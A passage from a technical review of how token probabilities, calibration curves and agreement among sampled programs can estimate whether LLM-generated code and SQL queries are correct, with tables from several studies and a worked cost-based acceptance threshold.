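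Rathnasuriya and Yang don't report how many outputs were repetitive, cut off or missing imports, so the cause remains open. A handful of odd programs can't be responsible, because the medians are reversed too. Removing all the repetitive, cut-off and import-missing outputs and recalculating the gaps would test the explanation. If it is right, a developer could catch many of these failures with a syntax check or a search for repeated text, without using a confidence score.

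### Accepting only the most confident programs

A developer who can't review every program might accept only those with the highest scores. Rathnasuriya and Yang ranked each model's programs by average token probability, kept the top 10%, 25% and so on, and measured how many of those worked. The share of programs accepted is called coverage.

| Benchmark | Model | All programs | Top 25% | Top 10% |
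|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 46.0% | not given | 65.8% |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 65.9% | 80.0% | not given |
| MBPP+ | OpenCoder | 71.2% | 67.4% | 71.1% |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.2% | not given | 0% |

CodeLlama's improvement on MBPP+ is unlikely to be luck, but its size is uncertain. The top 10% is only 38 programs, of which 25 worked, so the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 50% to 80%. A third of the accepted programs were still broken. Qwen2.5-Coder's improvement is somewhat more certain because it is based on 95 programs.

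On MBPP+, OpenCoder has the highest pass rate of the four models but did not improve, and DeepSeek-Coder improved only slightly. Both improved modestly on BigCodeBench. Selecting by average entropy gave similar results, with Qwen2.5-Coder reaching 78.9% at both 10% and 25% coverage on MBPP+.

The zeros on BigCodeBench can't be due to chance. At CodeLlama's pass rate, a random quarter of its programs would contain about 19 that work, but its most confident quarter contained none. This looks more like a block of at least 285 failures of some special kind, which would fit the explanation based on degenerate outputs. If broken programs in general only tended to score slightly higher, a few working ones would probably still be near the top.

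Whatever caused the reversal, a team that tested its acceptance rule on MBPP+ and then applied it to library-heavy tasks would have accepted only broken programs from CodeLlama. Rathnasuriya and Yang therefore advise against reusing a threshold across models or kinds of task.

### Leaving out comments

One way to reduce harmless surprises is to score only the tokens that affect the result, and comments are the easiest to leave out.

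*Code Is More Than Text*, however, found that leaving out comments made the score slightly worse, and recommends keeping them. With Qwen3-14B, the average entropy of the five most uncertain tokens had an AUROC of 0.728 over all tokens and 0.716 over code tokens alone. The difference of 0.012 is small and is reported without a confidence interval.

The amount of commenting may partly explain why comment tokens alone did worse than guessing, at 0.375. A program with many comments has more chances to contain five very uncertain comment tokens, so if heavily commented programs work more often, comment entropy will tend to be higher in working programs than in failing ones. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

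How much comments can affect a score depends on the model. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) measured the share of output tokens that were comments on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. It ranged from 0.1% for Gemini-Exp-1206, an experimental Google model, to 58.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-IT, a small open model. An average over all tokens would reflect almost entirely code for the Gemini model and mostly comments for the Gemma model.

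A large share of comments doesn't necessarily make an average over tokens unreliable, though. Comments make up 38.4% of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's tokens, yet in Bouchard and colleagues' study, length-normalised sequence probability ranked its Python programs more accurately than it ranked those of the other four models.

Deciding which code tokens to keep is harder. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) found that mispredicted tokens and highly uncertain ones often coincide, and that most errors involve identifiers and keywords. But identifiers include both names like `tally`, which are arbitrary, and library function names, which must be exact. Klassert's classifiers, which use a model's internal states instead of its probabilities, avoid that decision by selecting tokens by position. On BigCodeBench's instruction tasks, they did consistently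 better with only the states at line breaks than with those at every token.

### Filtering and merging SQL tokens

Filtering tokens is easier in SQL because the language's rules determine which differences are harmless. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2026) compares three scores that count different tokens. The full-token score counts every token. The schema-linked score counts only table names, column names and the values in conditions. The SQL-aware score drops extra spaces, redundant brackets and optional keywords such as `AS`, then merges alternatives that mean the same thing.

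Merging replaces the probability of the chosen token with the total probability of all its equivalents:

$$p'_j = \sum_{v \in E_j} P(v)$$

Here $E_j$ is the set of tokens that would have the same effect at position $j$. If a model gives `!=` a probability of 0.55 and `<>` 0.40, the merged probability is 0.95, because both mean "not equal". The method also merges upper-case and lower-case variants and, where this is safe, different orders of columns or conditions.

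The table gives AUROC for two models that scored their own queries without using execution results. It includes both the arithmetic mean and the product of the token probabilities.

| Benchmark | Tokens counted | GPT-3.5, mean | GPT-3.5, product | DeepSeek 6.7B, mean | DeepSeek 6.7B, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | all | 0.628 | 0.676 | 0.581 | 0.622 |
| Spider | schema-linked | 0.622 | 0.649 | 0.528 | 0.611 |
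| Spider | SQL-aware | 0.643 | 0.711 | 0.578 | 0.648 |
| BIRD | all | 0.630 | 0.573 | 0.597 | 0.511 |
| BIRD | schema-linked | 0.658 | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.538 |
| BIRD | SQL-aware | 0.681 | 0.597 | 0.638 | 0.563 |

The SQL-aware score beats the full-token score in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.05. Keeping only the schema-linked tokens helps on BIRD but hurts on Spider, so the discarded operators and keywords must also carry useful information.

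The paper's headline figures are higher (0.791 for GPT-3.5 and 0.831 for GPT-4o-mini on BIRD), but they include feedback from running the query. For GPT-3.5, that feedback alone raises the full-token mean from 0.630 to 0.749, and the SQL-aware filter adds another 0.04.

Entezari Maleki and colleagues then removed one part of the SQL-aware method at a time, again with feedback from running the query. AUROC fell most, by 5.7%, when they put the unimportant tokens back. It fell by 3.8% when they stopped merging upper and lower case, and by 1.2% or less when they undid any one of the other kinds of merging. Most of the benefit therefore comes from two simple steps, dropping unimportant tokens and ignoring case.

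Ramachandran and Sarawagi found that the product beats the mean on both Spider and BIRD. Here, the product beats the mean on Spider but clearly loses to it on BIRD, where queries are longer. One difference is that Ramachandran and Sarawagi mostly used one model to score another model's queries, and they probably pooled queries from a strong and a weak model.

Individual queries show what filtering can and can't fix. For a question about the number of positive comments, the model wrote this correct query:

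```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM comments WHERE Score > 60;
```

In one correct query, the opening `SELECT` had a probability of only 0.200, although a SQL query has few other ways to begin. The query's full-token mean was 0.79, lower than the 0.82 of a broken query that was meant to compare a user's posts with their votes but counted a post with three votes three times. The SQL-aware mean ranked the two correctly, at 0.999 for the correct query and 0.785 for the broken one. The schema-linked score can be more misleading than the full-token mean. Another broken query scored 0.98 on it, compared with 0.90 on the full-token mean.

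A high SQL-aware score doesn't guarantee sound logic either. One query with an SQL-aware mean of 0.98 was supposed to count under-age patients examined between 1990 and 1993. It checks whether the current year is less than three years after 1993, rather than checking the examination date. That condition has been false since 1996, so the query always returns zero. Entezari Maleki and colleagues list it as correct, so either the reference query also returned zero or the label is wrong.

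Filtering and merging mainly raise the scores of correct programs that score too low. They do little about fluent mistakes, because the tokens in those mistakes matter and already have high probabilities. In `has_close_pair`, any sensible filter would keep the `- 1` and the `i + 1`, and the score would stay high.

Merging is also harder in general-purpose code than in SQL. Swapping `!=` for `<>` leaves the rest of a query unchanged, but renaming `tally` changes every later line that uses it. To merge all the possible names, a system would have to add up the probabilities of whole programs instead of single tokens.

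## From a score to a probability that the code is correct

A score can rank programs well even if a program that scores 0.95 doesn't have a 95% chance of working. Gemini-2.5-Pro is an extreme case. The table shows its expected calibration error (ECE), as reported by Bouchard and colleagues, and Brier skill scores calculated from their Brier scores and pass rates. LNSP stands for length-normalised sequence probability.

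| Language | Pass rate | LNSP, ECE | LNSP, skill | Minimum probability, ECE | Minimum probability, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.91 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.824 | −8.4 |
| Java | 0.53 | 0.435 | −0.75 | 0.249 | −0.22 |
| SQL | 0.45 | 0.521 | −1.10 | 0.251 | −0.24 |

Length-normalised sequence probability appears almost perfectly calibrated on Python and very poorly calibrated on SQL, although the score hardly changes. It averages about 0.91 on Python and about 0.97 on SQL, while the pass rate falls by half. The low calibration error on Python is mostly a coincidence, because the pass rate happens to be close to the average score. Sequence probability has a Brier score of 0.078 on Python, compared with about 0.082 for predicting 91% every time, and rounding in the pass rate could account for that difference.

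Minimum token probability has the opposite problem on Python. It averages only about 0.09, so anyone who read it as the probability that the code is correct would discard nearly all the working programs. Yet it separates working programs from failing ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.762 against 0.580.

Across all 15 combinations of model and language, the raw minimum token probability never beats a constant prediction of the pass rate. Length-normalised sequence probability does so in two, by 0.05 or less. Minimum token negentropy sometimes beats the constant prediction without rescaling, with skill scores of 0.21 for GPT-4o-mini on Python and 0.11 for GPT-4o on SQL. But its skill score for Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python is −3.5, so it isn't safe to read as a probability either.

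### A good forecast of the wrong event

Spiess and colleagues ran what they believe is the first study of calibration for realistic code generation. They tested GPT-3.5, Codex and the open 16-billion-parameter model CodeGen2 on three tasks.

- For line completion, the models filled in one missing line in each of 1,988 functions from open-source Python projects.
- For function synthesis, they wrote whole functions for the 164 HumanEval problems and 880 problems from MBPP.
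- For program repair, they fixed 120 one-line bugs from Defects4J, which has tests, and 3,000 from SStubs, where a fix had to match the original exactly.

Codex's probabilities were well calibrated for predicting the next token. Tokens to which it assigned a probability of 0.7 matched the original file about 70% of the time. Training a model to predict text should have roughly this effect. But these probabilities are not estimates of whether the finished code will pass its tests.

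In line completion, the product of the token probabilities after Platt scaling had a skill score of 0.38 to 0.43 for predicting whether a line would match the original exactly, but only 0.07 to 0.09 for predicting whether it would pass the project's tests.

Among completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests. One that failed, a line meant to remove jobs with a given tag from a list, had an average of 91%. Completions scoring above 90% were still more likely to pass than completions overall, of which only 29% to 33% passed, depending on the model.

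### The product and the average, before and after scaling

Spiess and colleagues compared the product of the token probabilities with their arithmetic mean. The table gives Brier skill scores before and after Platt scaling, excluding CodeGen2 on repair, where the model often repeated the faulty line and got less than 1% right.

| Task | Model | Pass rate | Product, raw | Average, raw | Product, scaled | Average, scaled |
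|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | GPT-3.5 | 33% | −0.03 | −0.87 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Line completion | Codex | 33% | −0.02 | −1.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Line completion | CodeGen2 | 29% | −0.02 | −1.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | 65% | −1.70 | −0.18 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| HumanEval | Codex | 47% | −0.77 | −0.38 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| HumanEval | CodeGen2 | 23% | −0.30 | −2.39 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
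| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 72% | −2.50 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| MBPP | Codex | 62% | −1.52 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| MBPP | CodeGen2 | 29% | −0.41 | −1.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Repair, Defects4J | GPT-3.5 | 19% | −0.63 | −3.39 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Repair, Defects4J | Codex | 23% | −0.39 | −2.68 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Repair, SStubs | GPT-3.5 | 20% | −0.50 | −2.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Repair, SStubs | Codex | 28% | 0.00 | −1.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

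Before scaling, the product does better in every row with a pass rate of 33% or less, and the average does better in every row with a pass rate of 47% or more. The product is close to 0 for most whole functions, while the average is close to 1, so the better raw score is usually the one nearer the pass rate. Giving every program a score of 0 would give a skill score of $-r/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the pass rate. For GPT-3.5 on MBPP that is −2.57, almost the same as the product's −2.50. The raw comparison is therefore very weak evidence of which score contains more information.

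Scaling removes this effect, but neither the product nor the average is better overall. The product is better for GPT-3.5 on both sets of functions, the average is better for Codex on both, and the two are practically tied on line completion. Spiess and colleagues also tried the geometric mean and found small but consistent improvements, but don't report the figures.

No score is useful for the Defects4J repairs, even after scaling, although a test on only 120 bugs could easily have missed a small amount of skill.

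### When every program gets the pass rate

If working and broken programs have similar scores, Platt scaling fits a nearly flat curve, and every program gets a probability close to the pass rate. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse, because all the programs end up in the same bin. The ECE is then close to zero, but the probabilities are no use for choosing between programs.

Scaling reduced ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, averaged over all of Spiess and colleagues' scores and tasks. However, many of the scaled scores were no better than a constant prediction of the pass rate, which has a Brier skill score of 0. Spiess and colleagues therefore leave out the scaled ECE wherever the skill score is below 0.05, and Lin and colleagues report bin coverage for the same reason.

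Rathnasuriya and Yang found the same problem with four newer models. They calibrated average token probability, average entropy and versions of both that use only the most uncertain 10% of each program's tokens. The table shows the results for average token probability with Platt scaling. Its "constant" column, calculated from the pass rates, gives the Brier score for always predicting the pass rate.

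| Benchmark | Model | Brier, raw | Brier, scaled | Brier, constant | Skill, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 0.459 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.001 |
| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.300 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.001 |
| MBPP+ | OpenCoder | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.000 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.273 | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.010 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 0.856 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.659 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.000 |
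| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 0.666 | 0.182 | 0.181 | 0.000 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.781 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

CodeLlama's Brier score on BigCodeBench falls from 0.856 to 0.061 after calibration, but predicting 6.5% for every program would do just as well, because the model passes only 6.5% of the tasks. Across all four uncertainty scores, both benchmarks and two calibration methods, the highest skill score was 0.041, from Qwen2.5-Coder's least confident tokens on MBPP+.

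The second method was isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps instead of a smooth curve. It can fit patterns that a logistic curve can't, but it can also fit noise. On MBPP+, with only 378 programs, it had a lower skill score than Platt scaling in 12 of 16 comparisons.

### How much skill a ranking allows

Platt scaling can't produce more skill than the ranking supports, and a rough formula shows the limit. It uses the earlier bell-curve approximation for AUROC, with the same spread for working and broken programs and with $d$ as the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

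$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{skill} \approx \frac{r(1-r)\,d^2}{1 + r(1-r)\,d^2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $r$ is the pass rate. The second formula gives the share of the variation in correctness that a straight-line prediction from the score can explain.

| AUROC | Skill at a 50% pass rate | Skill at a 70% pass rate | Skill at a 90% pass rate |
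|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

This is a textbook approximation, not a finding from any of these studies, but it is within 0.06 of the measured skill for all 26 scaled results in Spiess and colleagues' comparison of the product and the average. They also plot AUROC against skill after scaling and find a strong relationship, whereas AUROC does not predict ECE well.

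Rathnasuriya and Yang's result is therefore not surprising. On MBPP+, perplexity, which is closely related to average token probability, has AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62 for their four models. With AUROCs this low, even a better calibration method could not have raised the skill score above about 0.04.

Bouchard and colleagues didn't test scaling on Gemini-2.5-Pro, but the formula also suggests that minimum token probability could reach a skill score of about 0.08 on Python and 0.03 on SQL after scaling. Length-normalised sequence probability would reach about 0.01 on Python and less than that on SQL, where nearly every query would get a probability close to 45%. Minimum token probability has the worse raw calibration on Python but would give the better probability after scaling.

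### Fitting the curve

To fit a curve, a team needs programs that its chosen model has written for the intended kind of task, and tests that show which programs work. The team then calculates each program's score, usually takes the logarithm, and fits the slope and intercept. If the scores cluster just below 1, the team should spread them out before fitting, for instance by dividing by their standard deviation, so that a penalty on steep slopes doesn't flatten the curve.

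#### How many programs

Spiess and colleagues fitted curves to random samples of programs of different sizes and tested each curve on the remaining programs, repeating this 500 times. Scaling sometimes needed more than 64 labelled programs to produce positive skill and a lower ECE, and the results kept improving as the sample size grew into the hundreds.

Small samples fail because estimating each parameter from $n$ programs lowers skill on new programs by about $1/n$, so a curve with two parameters lowers it by about $2/n$. At 20 programs the reduction is 0.10, which would cancel out most of the skill scores in the table above. It is 0.03 at 64 programs and below 0.01 at 300.

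A team needs more programs when the pass rate is high. If 91% of programs work, a sample of 64 contains only about six failures, which is too few to show what scores failing programs tend to get. The team would do better to collect programs until it has several dozen failures.

#### Testing on different problems

A curve must be tested on different programs from the ones used to fit it. Like Spiess and colleagues, Rathnasuriya and Yang used five-fold cross-validation, holding out one fifth of the programs (a fold) at a time for testing. They also kept the pass rate about the same in every fold, which helps when very few programs work.

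If the data contains several programs for each problem, all the programs for a given problem should go in the same fold. Otherwise a flexible method may learn which problems are easy and appear to work better than it would on new ones. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) avoided this by fitting its curves on 50 security-related tasks and testing them on 50 others.

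Another of their measures shows how misleading the results can be without such a split. It scored each program by the share of the 20 programs for its task that passed the security check. The ECE was practically zero, but only because the score was calculated from the same results of that check it was supposed to predict. The score also couldn't separate a secure program from an insecure one for the same task, since all 20 had the same score.

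### Using a curve on another task

Spiess and colleagues tested whether a curve fitted on one task works on another. They fitted a curve to GPT-3.5's product of token probabilities on line completion and applied it to function synthesis. Curves fitted on the synthesis tasks themselves had an average skill score of 0.12 and an ECE of 0.08. The line-completion curve had an average skill score of −1.28, which is far worse than predicting the pass rate for every function, and an ECE of 0.54.

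The likely cause is that a whole function has many more tokens than a single line, so the product of its token probabilities is much lower. A curve fitted to single lines maps such a low product to a low probability that the code is correct. GPT-3.5 passed an average of 68% of the problems in the two function benchmarks. If nearly all the errors were underestimates, an ECE of 0.54 means that the curve predicted a pass rate of about 14%.

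Transfer between the two sets of functions worked much better. Fitting the curve to HumanEval and applying it to MBPP, or the reverse, lowered the average skill score only from 0.14 to 0.12 and improved ECE from 0.07 to 0.05. However, this test used a different score, the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its code was correct, so the two experiments don't separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the score. Both sets consist of short Python functions with similar pass rates, which probably helped.

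Where only the pass rate changes, refitting the whole curve may not be necessary. If working programs have the same spread of scores as before, and so do broken ones, Bayes' rule gives the new intercept:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} + \log\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{1-r_{\text{new}}} - \log\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{1-r_{\text{old}}}$$

This needs only an estimate of the new pass rate. It would not have been enough for the move from lines to functions, because the scores themselves changed. A new model or language usually changes the scores too, so the safe choice is to fit a new curve for each combination of model, language and kind of task. Lin and colleagues use local Platt scaling to fit separate curves even within one task.

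### Choosing an acceptance threshold

Even a high threshold on the raw score can be useless for filtering out faulty code. Siddiq and colleagues had Gemini-2.0-Flash write code for 100 security-related Python tasks and counted a program as secure only if it passed its functional tests and resisted a test attack. At temperature zero, 16.5% of the programs were secure. The other 83.5% all had a token-probability score of at least 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted them all.

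With a fitted curve, the threshold can come from the costs of each decision. Suppose a team has fitted minimum token probability to several hundred of its own programs, with these invented values:

$$\hat{P}(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.8\,\ln \text{MTP} \,+\, 2.6)}}$$

| Minimum token probability | Estimated chance that the program works |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% |
| 0.20 | 79% |
| 0.40 | 87% |
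| 0.60 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 1.00 | 93% |

Reviewing a program takes 10 minutes, and a bug that slips through costs 100 minutes more than one caught in review. Skipping the review saves time on average if the expected cost of a bug is below the cost of the review:

$$(1 - \hat{P}) \times 100 < 10, \qquad \text{so} \quad \hat{P} > 0.90.$$

To find the matching raw score, the team solves the curve for the minimum token probability:

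$$\text{MTP} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\ln(0.90/0.10) - 2.6}{0.8}\right) \approx 0.60$$

The team can therefore accept programs with a minimum token probability above 0.60 without a review. The same method gives a lower threshold for discarding programs. If a working program saves 30 minutes of writing, a 10-minute review is worthwhile only when the program has more than a one-third chance of working, which corresponds to a minimum of about 0.016 on this curve. Programs between the two thresholds get a normal review. This policy is similar to the three-level one that Spiess and colleagues propose.

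The curve also shows when no threshold will work. If a missed bug lost the team 200 minutes instead of 100, they would need a 95% chance of success to skip a review. But even a program whose tokens all had a probability of 1 would have only a 93% chance, so every program would need a review.

With a 90% threshold, each accepted program has at least a 90% estimated chance of being correct. If the team only wants 90% of the accepted programs to work overall, it can set a lower threshold and accept more. To find that threshold, it has to average the estimated probabilities of the programs that would be accepted, because the overall rate depends on how many programs have each score.

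Before relying on the threshold, the team should test it on programs that it didn't use to fit the curve and count how many of the accepted ones work. A logistic curve either rises or falls across the whole range of scores, so it may be wrong at the top of the range even if it fits well overall. The test also needs enough accepted programs. If 45 of 50 work, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 79% to 96%, which is too wide to confirm a 90% target.

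## Access, cost and what other signals add

A fitted curve is useful only if the model's token probabilities are available. Sequence probability, both means and minimum token probability need only the probability of each token the model wrote. Probability margin also needs the probability of the second most likely token, so the request must specify at least two top tokens per position. Negentropy needs the probabilities of the top $K$ tokens. Entropy over the whole vocabulary is practical only with an open model, because commercial services return at most 20 alternatives.

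### Which services return token probabilities

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, describes an option that returns the log probability of each token in the model's output, along with a list of alternative tokens and their log probabilities. Support varies by model, and the best evidence on this comes from users. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026. All four returned log probabilities for the tokens they generated. Requests for two or more alternatives per token worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on the other three, so margin and negentropy could not be computed for those models. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though not from GPT-5.4-mini.

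These results apply with reasoning switched off. One error message in the thread reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who had switched reasoning off still got an empty list of log probabilities whenever the output had to follow a fixed JSON format. According to EvoLink, which resells access to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting to turn reasoning off. If log probabilities are still unavailable with reasoning on, those two models return no token probabilities.

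Google has also restricted access to log probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to get the chosen tokens' log probabilities and 1 to 20 alternatives through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why the option had stopped working. The reply was that this is intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The option still worked for that user on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison.

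Anyone who runs an open model can read the raw values for the whole vocabulary and calculate every score. An open model can also score a finished program that another model wrote, in a single pass. Ramachandran and Sarawagi did this for SQL. This method may be the only way to get a token-based score for code from a closed model that hides its probabilities.

### Choices that change the numbers

Software can report a token's probability before or after it applies the temperature. In the age-check example, the model gives `>=` a probability of 0.71 and `>` 0.24. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of `>=` rises to about 0.90. Truncation methods such as top-p sampling have a similar effect. Top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, then rescales their probabilities. With a total of 0.9, it keeps both operators, and the probability of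 `>=` becomes about 0.75. With a total of 0.7, it keeps only `>=`, whose probability becomes 1. These changes vary from position to position, so they can change how programs rank as well as their scores.

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, `output_logits` returns the raw values and `output_scores` returns them after temperature and truncation. vLLM, a common server for open models, reports the raw version by default. A developer can test a commercial service by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the first token of each reply. If the token is the same but its probability changes a lot, the service applies temperature before calculating the probabilities it reports.

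The scores also depend on which tokens are counted as part of the program. Chat models often wrap code in a fence (a line of backticks) and add a sentence before it. Suppose a program has 50 tokens, all with probability 0.98, and the reply opens with a word that had a probability of 0.30. Counting that word lowers the geometric mean only from 0.98 to 0.96, but it lowers the product from 0.36 to 0.11 and the minimum from 0.98 to 0.30. Counting the end marker can lower the scores too. If the model split its probability between stopping and adding a usage example, the marker might have a probability of 0.55, even though the function is finished either way.

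Bouchard and colleagues define their scores over all tokens of the response and don't mention removing code fences, comments or explanations. Their figures for minimum token probability may therefore partly reflect uncertainty about how to open or close a reply. It is safest to score only the tokens inside the code block, and to use the same rule when fitting the curve and when applying it.

Some responses contain no program. Klassert could not extract a code block from 25% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses to LiveCodeBench problems, or from 11% of Qwen3-Coder's. Studies that count such responses as failures probably report higher AUROCs than studies that drop them, because a missing program is easier to recognise than a wrong one.

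### Comparing ten more programs

The main alternative to token probabilities is to have the model solve the problem several times and check whether the solutions agree. Disagreement suggests an error, because correct programs all do the same thing while broken ones can be wrong in many different ways.

Bouchard and colleagues sampled ten more programs per problem at a temperature of 1. A judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then read pairs of programs and decided whether they would give the same outputs for the same inputs. The simplest score, the functional equivalence rate, is the share of the ten that match the original. Functional entropy instead sorts all 11 programs into groups that behave alike and measures how spread out the groups are:

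$$\text{FE} = -\sum_{C} P(C)\log P(C), \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{FE}}{\log 11}$$

Here $P(C)$ is the share of the programs in group $C$. If the groups have 8, 2 and 1 members, the confidence is 0.68, even when the original program is alone in its group and its equivalence rate is 0. Functional entropy therefore measures how uncertain the model is about the problem, not whether this particular program is typical.

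The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models, calculated from the published results for each model.

| Score | Extra work per problem | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum token negentropy | none | 0.776 | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Confidence stated in words | 1 call to the model | 0.703 | 0.595 | 0.641 |
| Probability of "True" | 1 call to the model | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.719 |
| Textual and structural similarity (CodeBLEU) | 10 programs | 0.783 | 0.672 | not available |
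| Functional equivalence rate | 10 programs, 10 judge calls | 0.853 | 0.668 | 0.726 |
| Functional entropy | 10 programs, up to 55 judge calls | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| Functional entropy weighted by token probability | as above | 0.811 | 0.674 | 0.719 |

On Python, the functional equivalence rate and functional entropy both score between 0.83 and 0.87 for every model, including Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose averaged token probabilities are close to useless. Functional entropy scores about 0.08 higher than the best token-based measure on Python and SQL, but only 0.02 higher on Java, where CodeBLEU does equally well without a judge.

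The weak Java results fit the earlier suspicion that the benchmark is at fault. Functional entropy falls by 0.18 from Python to Java, more than any token-based score, even though Java's boilerplate shouldn't matter much to a judge that compares behaviour.

Adding token probabilities to the samples didn't help overall. The method in the last row of the table weights each program by its length-normalised sequence probability before measuring the spread, and this lowered the average on Python and SQL. For GPT-4o on SQL, the AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.624. A drop that large is odd because these probabilities usually lie close together, so the weights should be nearly equal and the scores almost unchanged. The weighted version came first only for GPT-4o-mini on Java, by 0.004. Bouchard and colleagues also tried two other combinations, which never came first.

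Functional entropy also works better as a probability estimate in some cases. For GPT-4o-mini on Python, its raw Brier skill score is 0.39, compared with 0.21 for minimum token negentropy. On Java, though, functional entropy is no better than always predicting the pass rate for four of the five models, and only marginally better for GPT-4o.

#### How good the judge has to be

Earlier methods for ordinary text use a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one sentence implies another, to group answers. On code, such a model put all 11 programs in one group for over 80% of the Python and SQL problems, and the resulting entropy was mostly no better than guessing.

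The LLM judge made far fewer mistakes of this kind. When Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs, 93% to 97% of the groups with more than one member were consistent. The judge was more likely to separate programs that belonged together. It left 10% to 18% of the Python programs and up to 45% of the correct SQL queries outside their main group. Using a cheaper judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, changed AUROC by little more than 0.01, while using GPT-4o-mini lowered it by up to 0.065.

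No judge can help when the model makes the same mistake every time. If all 11 programs compare only neighbouring elements, as `has_close_pair` does, they agree perfectly, so the confidence is 1 even though they are all wrong.

#### What the extra programs cost

For GPT-4o on Python, one program cost $0.004, ten more samples cost $0.036, and the judge added $0.002 to $0.010, for a total of 10 to 13 times the price of the program alone. Bouchard and colleagues call the judging costs modest, which is true for expensive models. But for GPT-4o-mini, the judge can cost several times as much as the samples, and the total is between 20 and 60 times the price of one program. Using five samples instead of ten roughly halves the sampling cost and, in most settings, keeps AUROC within 0.01 or 0.02 of the ten-sample result.

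The money spent on sampling could instead buy a better model. One Python program from Gemini-2.5-Pro cost $0.009, about a fifth of the price of a GPT-4o program with ten samples and a judge. Gemini-2.5-Pro also solved 91% of the problems, compared with 56% for GPT-4o. Sampling makes most sense for a team that already uses the best model it can get, or that can't switch.

It would be cheaper to calculate minimum token negentropy for every program and generate more samples only for those that score low. If 30% of GPT-4o's Python programs needed more samples, the average cost would be about $0.017 instead of $0.046. Bouchard and colleagues didn't test this combination, so its accuracy is unknown.

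### Agreement without a judge

In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) compared a model's probabilities with agreement among five sampled programs, using LiveCodeBench problems and two older models, GPT-3.5 and CodeGen-6B. They grouped the programs using symbolic execution, which follows a program's paths with variables in place of concrete inputs and searches for an input on which two programs differ. They treated two programs as equivalent if the tool found no such input within ten seconds.

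For GPT-3.5, the probability of the model's top answer had a correlation of 0.17 with the share of tests passed on easy problems. The correlation was 0.11 on medium problems, 0.09 on hard ones and 0.02 for CodeGen-6B, none of them statistically significant. Uncertainty based on agreement among samples correlated much more strongly with the share of tests passed on easy problems, at −0.51 to −0.56 for GPT-3.5 and −0.24 to −0.31 for CodeGen-6B. These correlations should be negative, since high uncertainty should go with few passed tests. A version that ignored token probabilities and counted every sample equally did about as well as one that used them.

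There are two reasons to distrust the low correlations reported for probability. First, the sums may include more than the tokens of the written code. In their worked example, Sharma and David give a log-probability of −584.9 for a correct seven-line function. Even if that function had 200 tokens, the average length in their data, the geometric mean of its token probabilities would be about 0.05, while other studies find averages above 0.9. Second, Pearson correlation measures linear association, and products of token probabilities span so many orders of magnitude that a few large values can dominate the result, even if the ranking is good.

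They also tested a rule that withholds programs when uncertainty is high. It classified 78% to 81% of the programs correctly. Their table lists 0.01% as wrongly accepted, which can't be right because one wrong acceptance among at most 831 problems would be more than 0.1%. The table's percentages add up to roughly 100 only if the figure is 1%. That would still be a low rate, but the rule also withheld many good programs.

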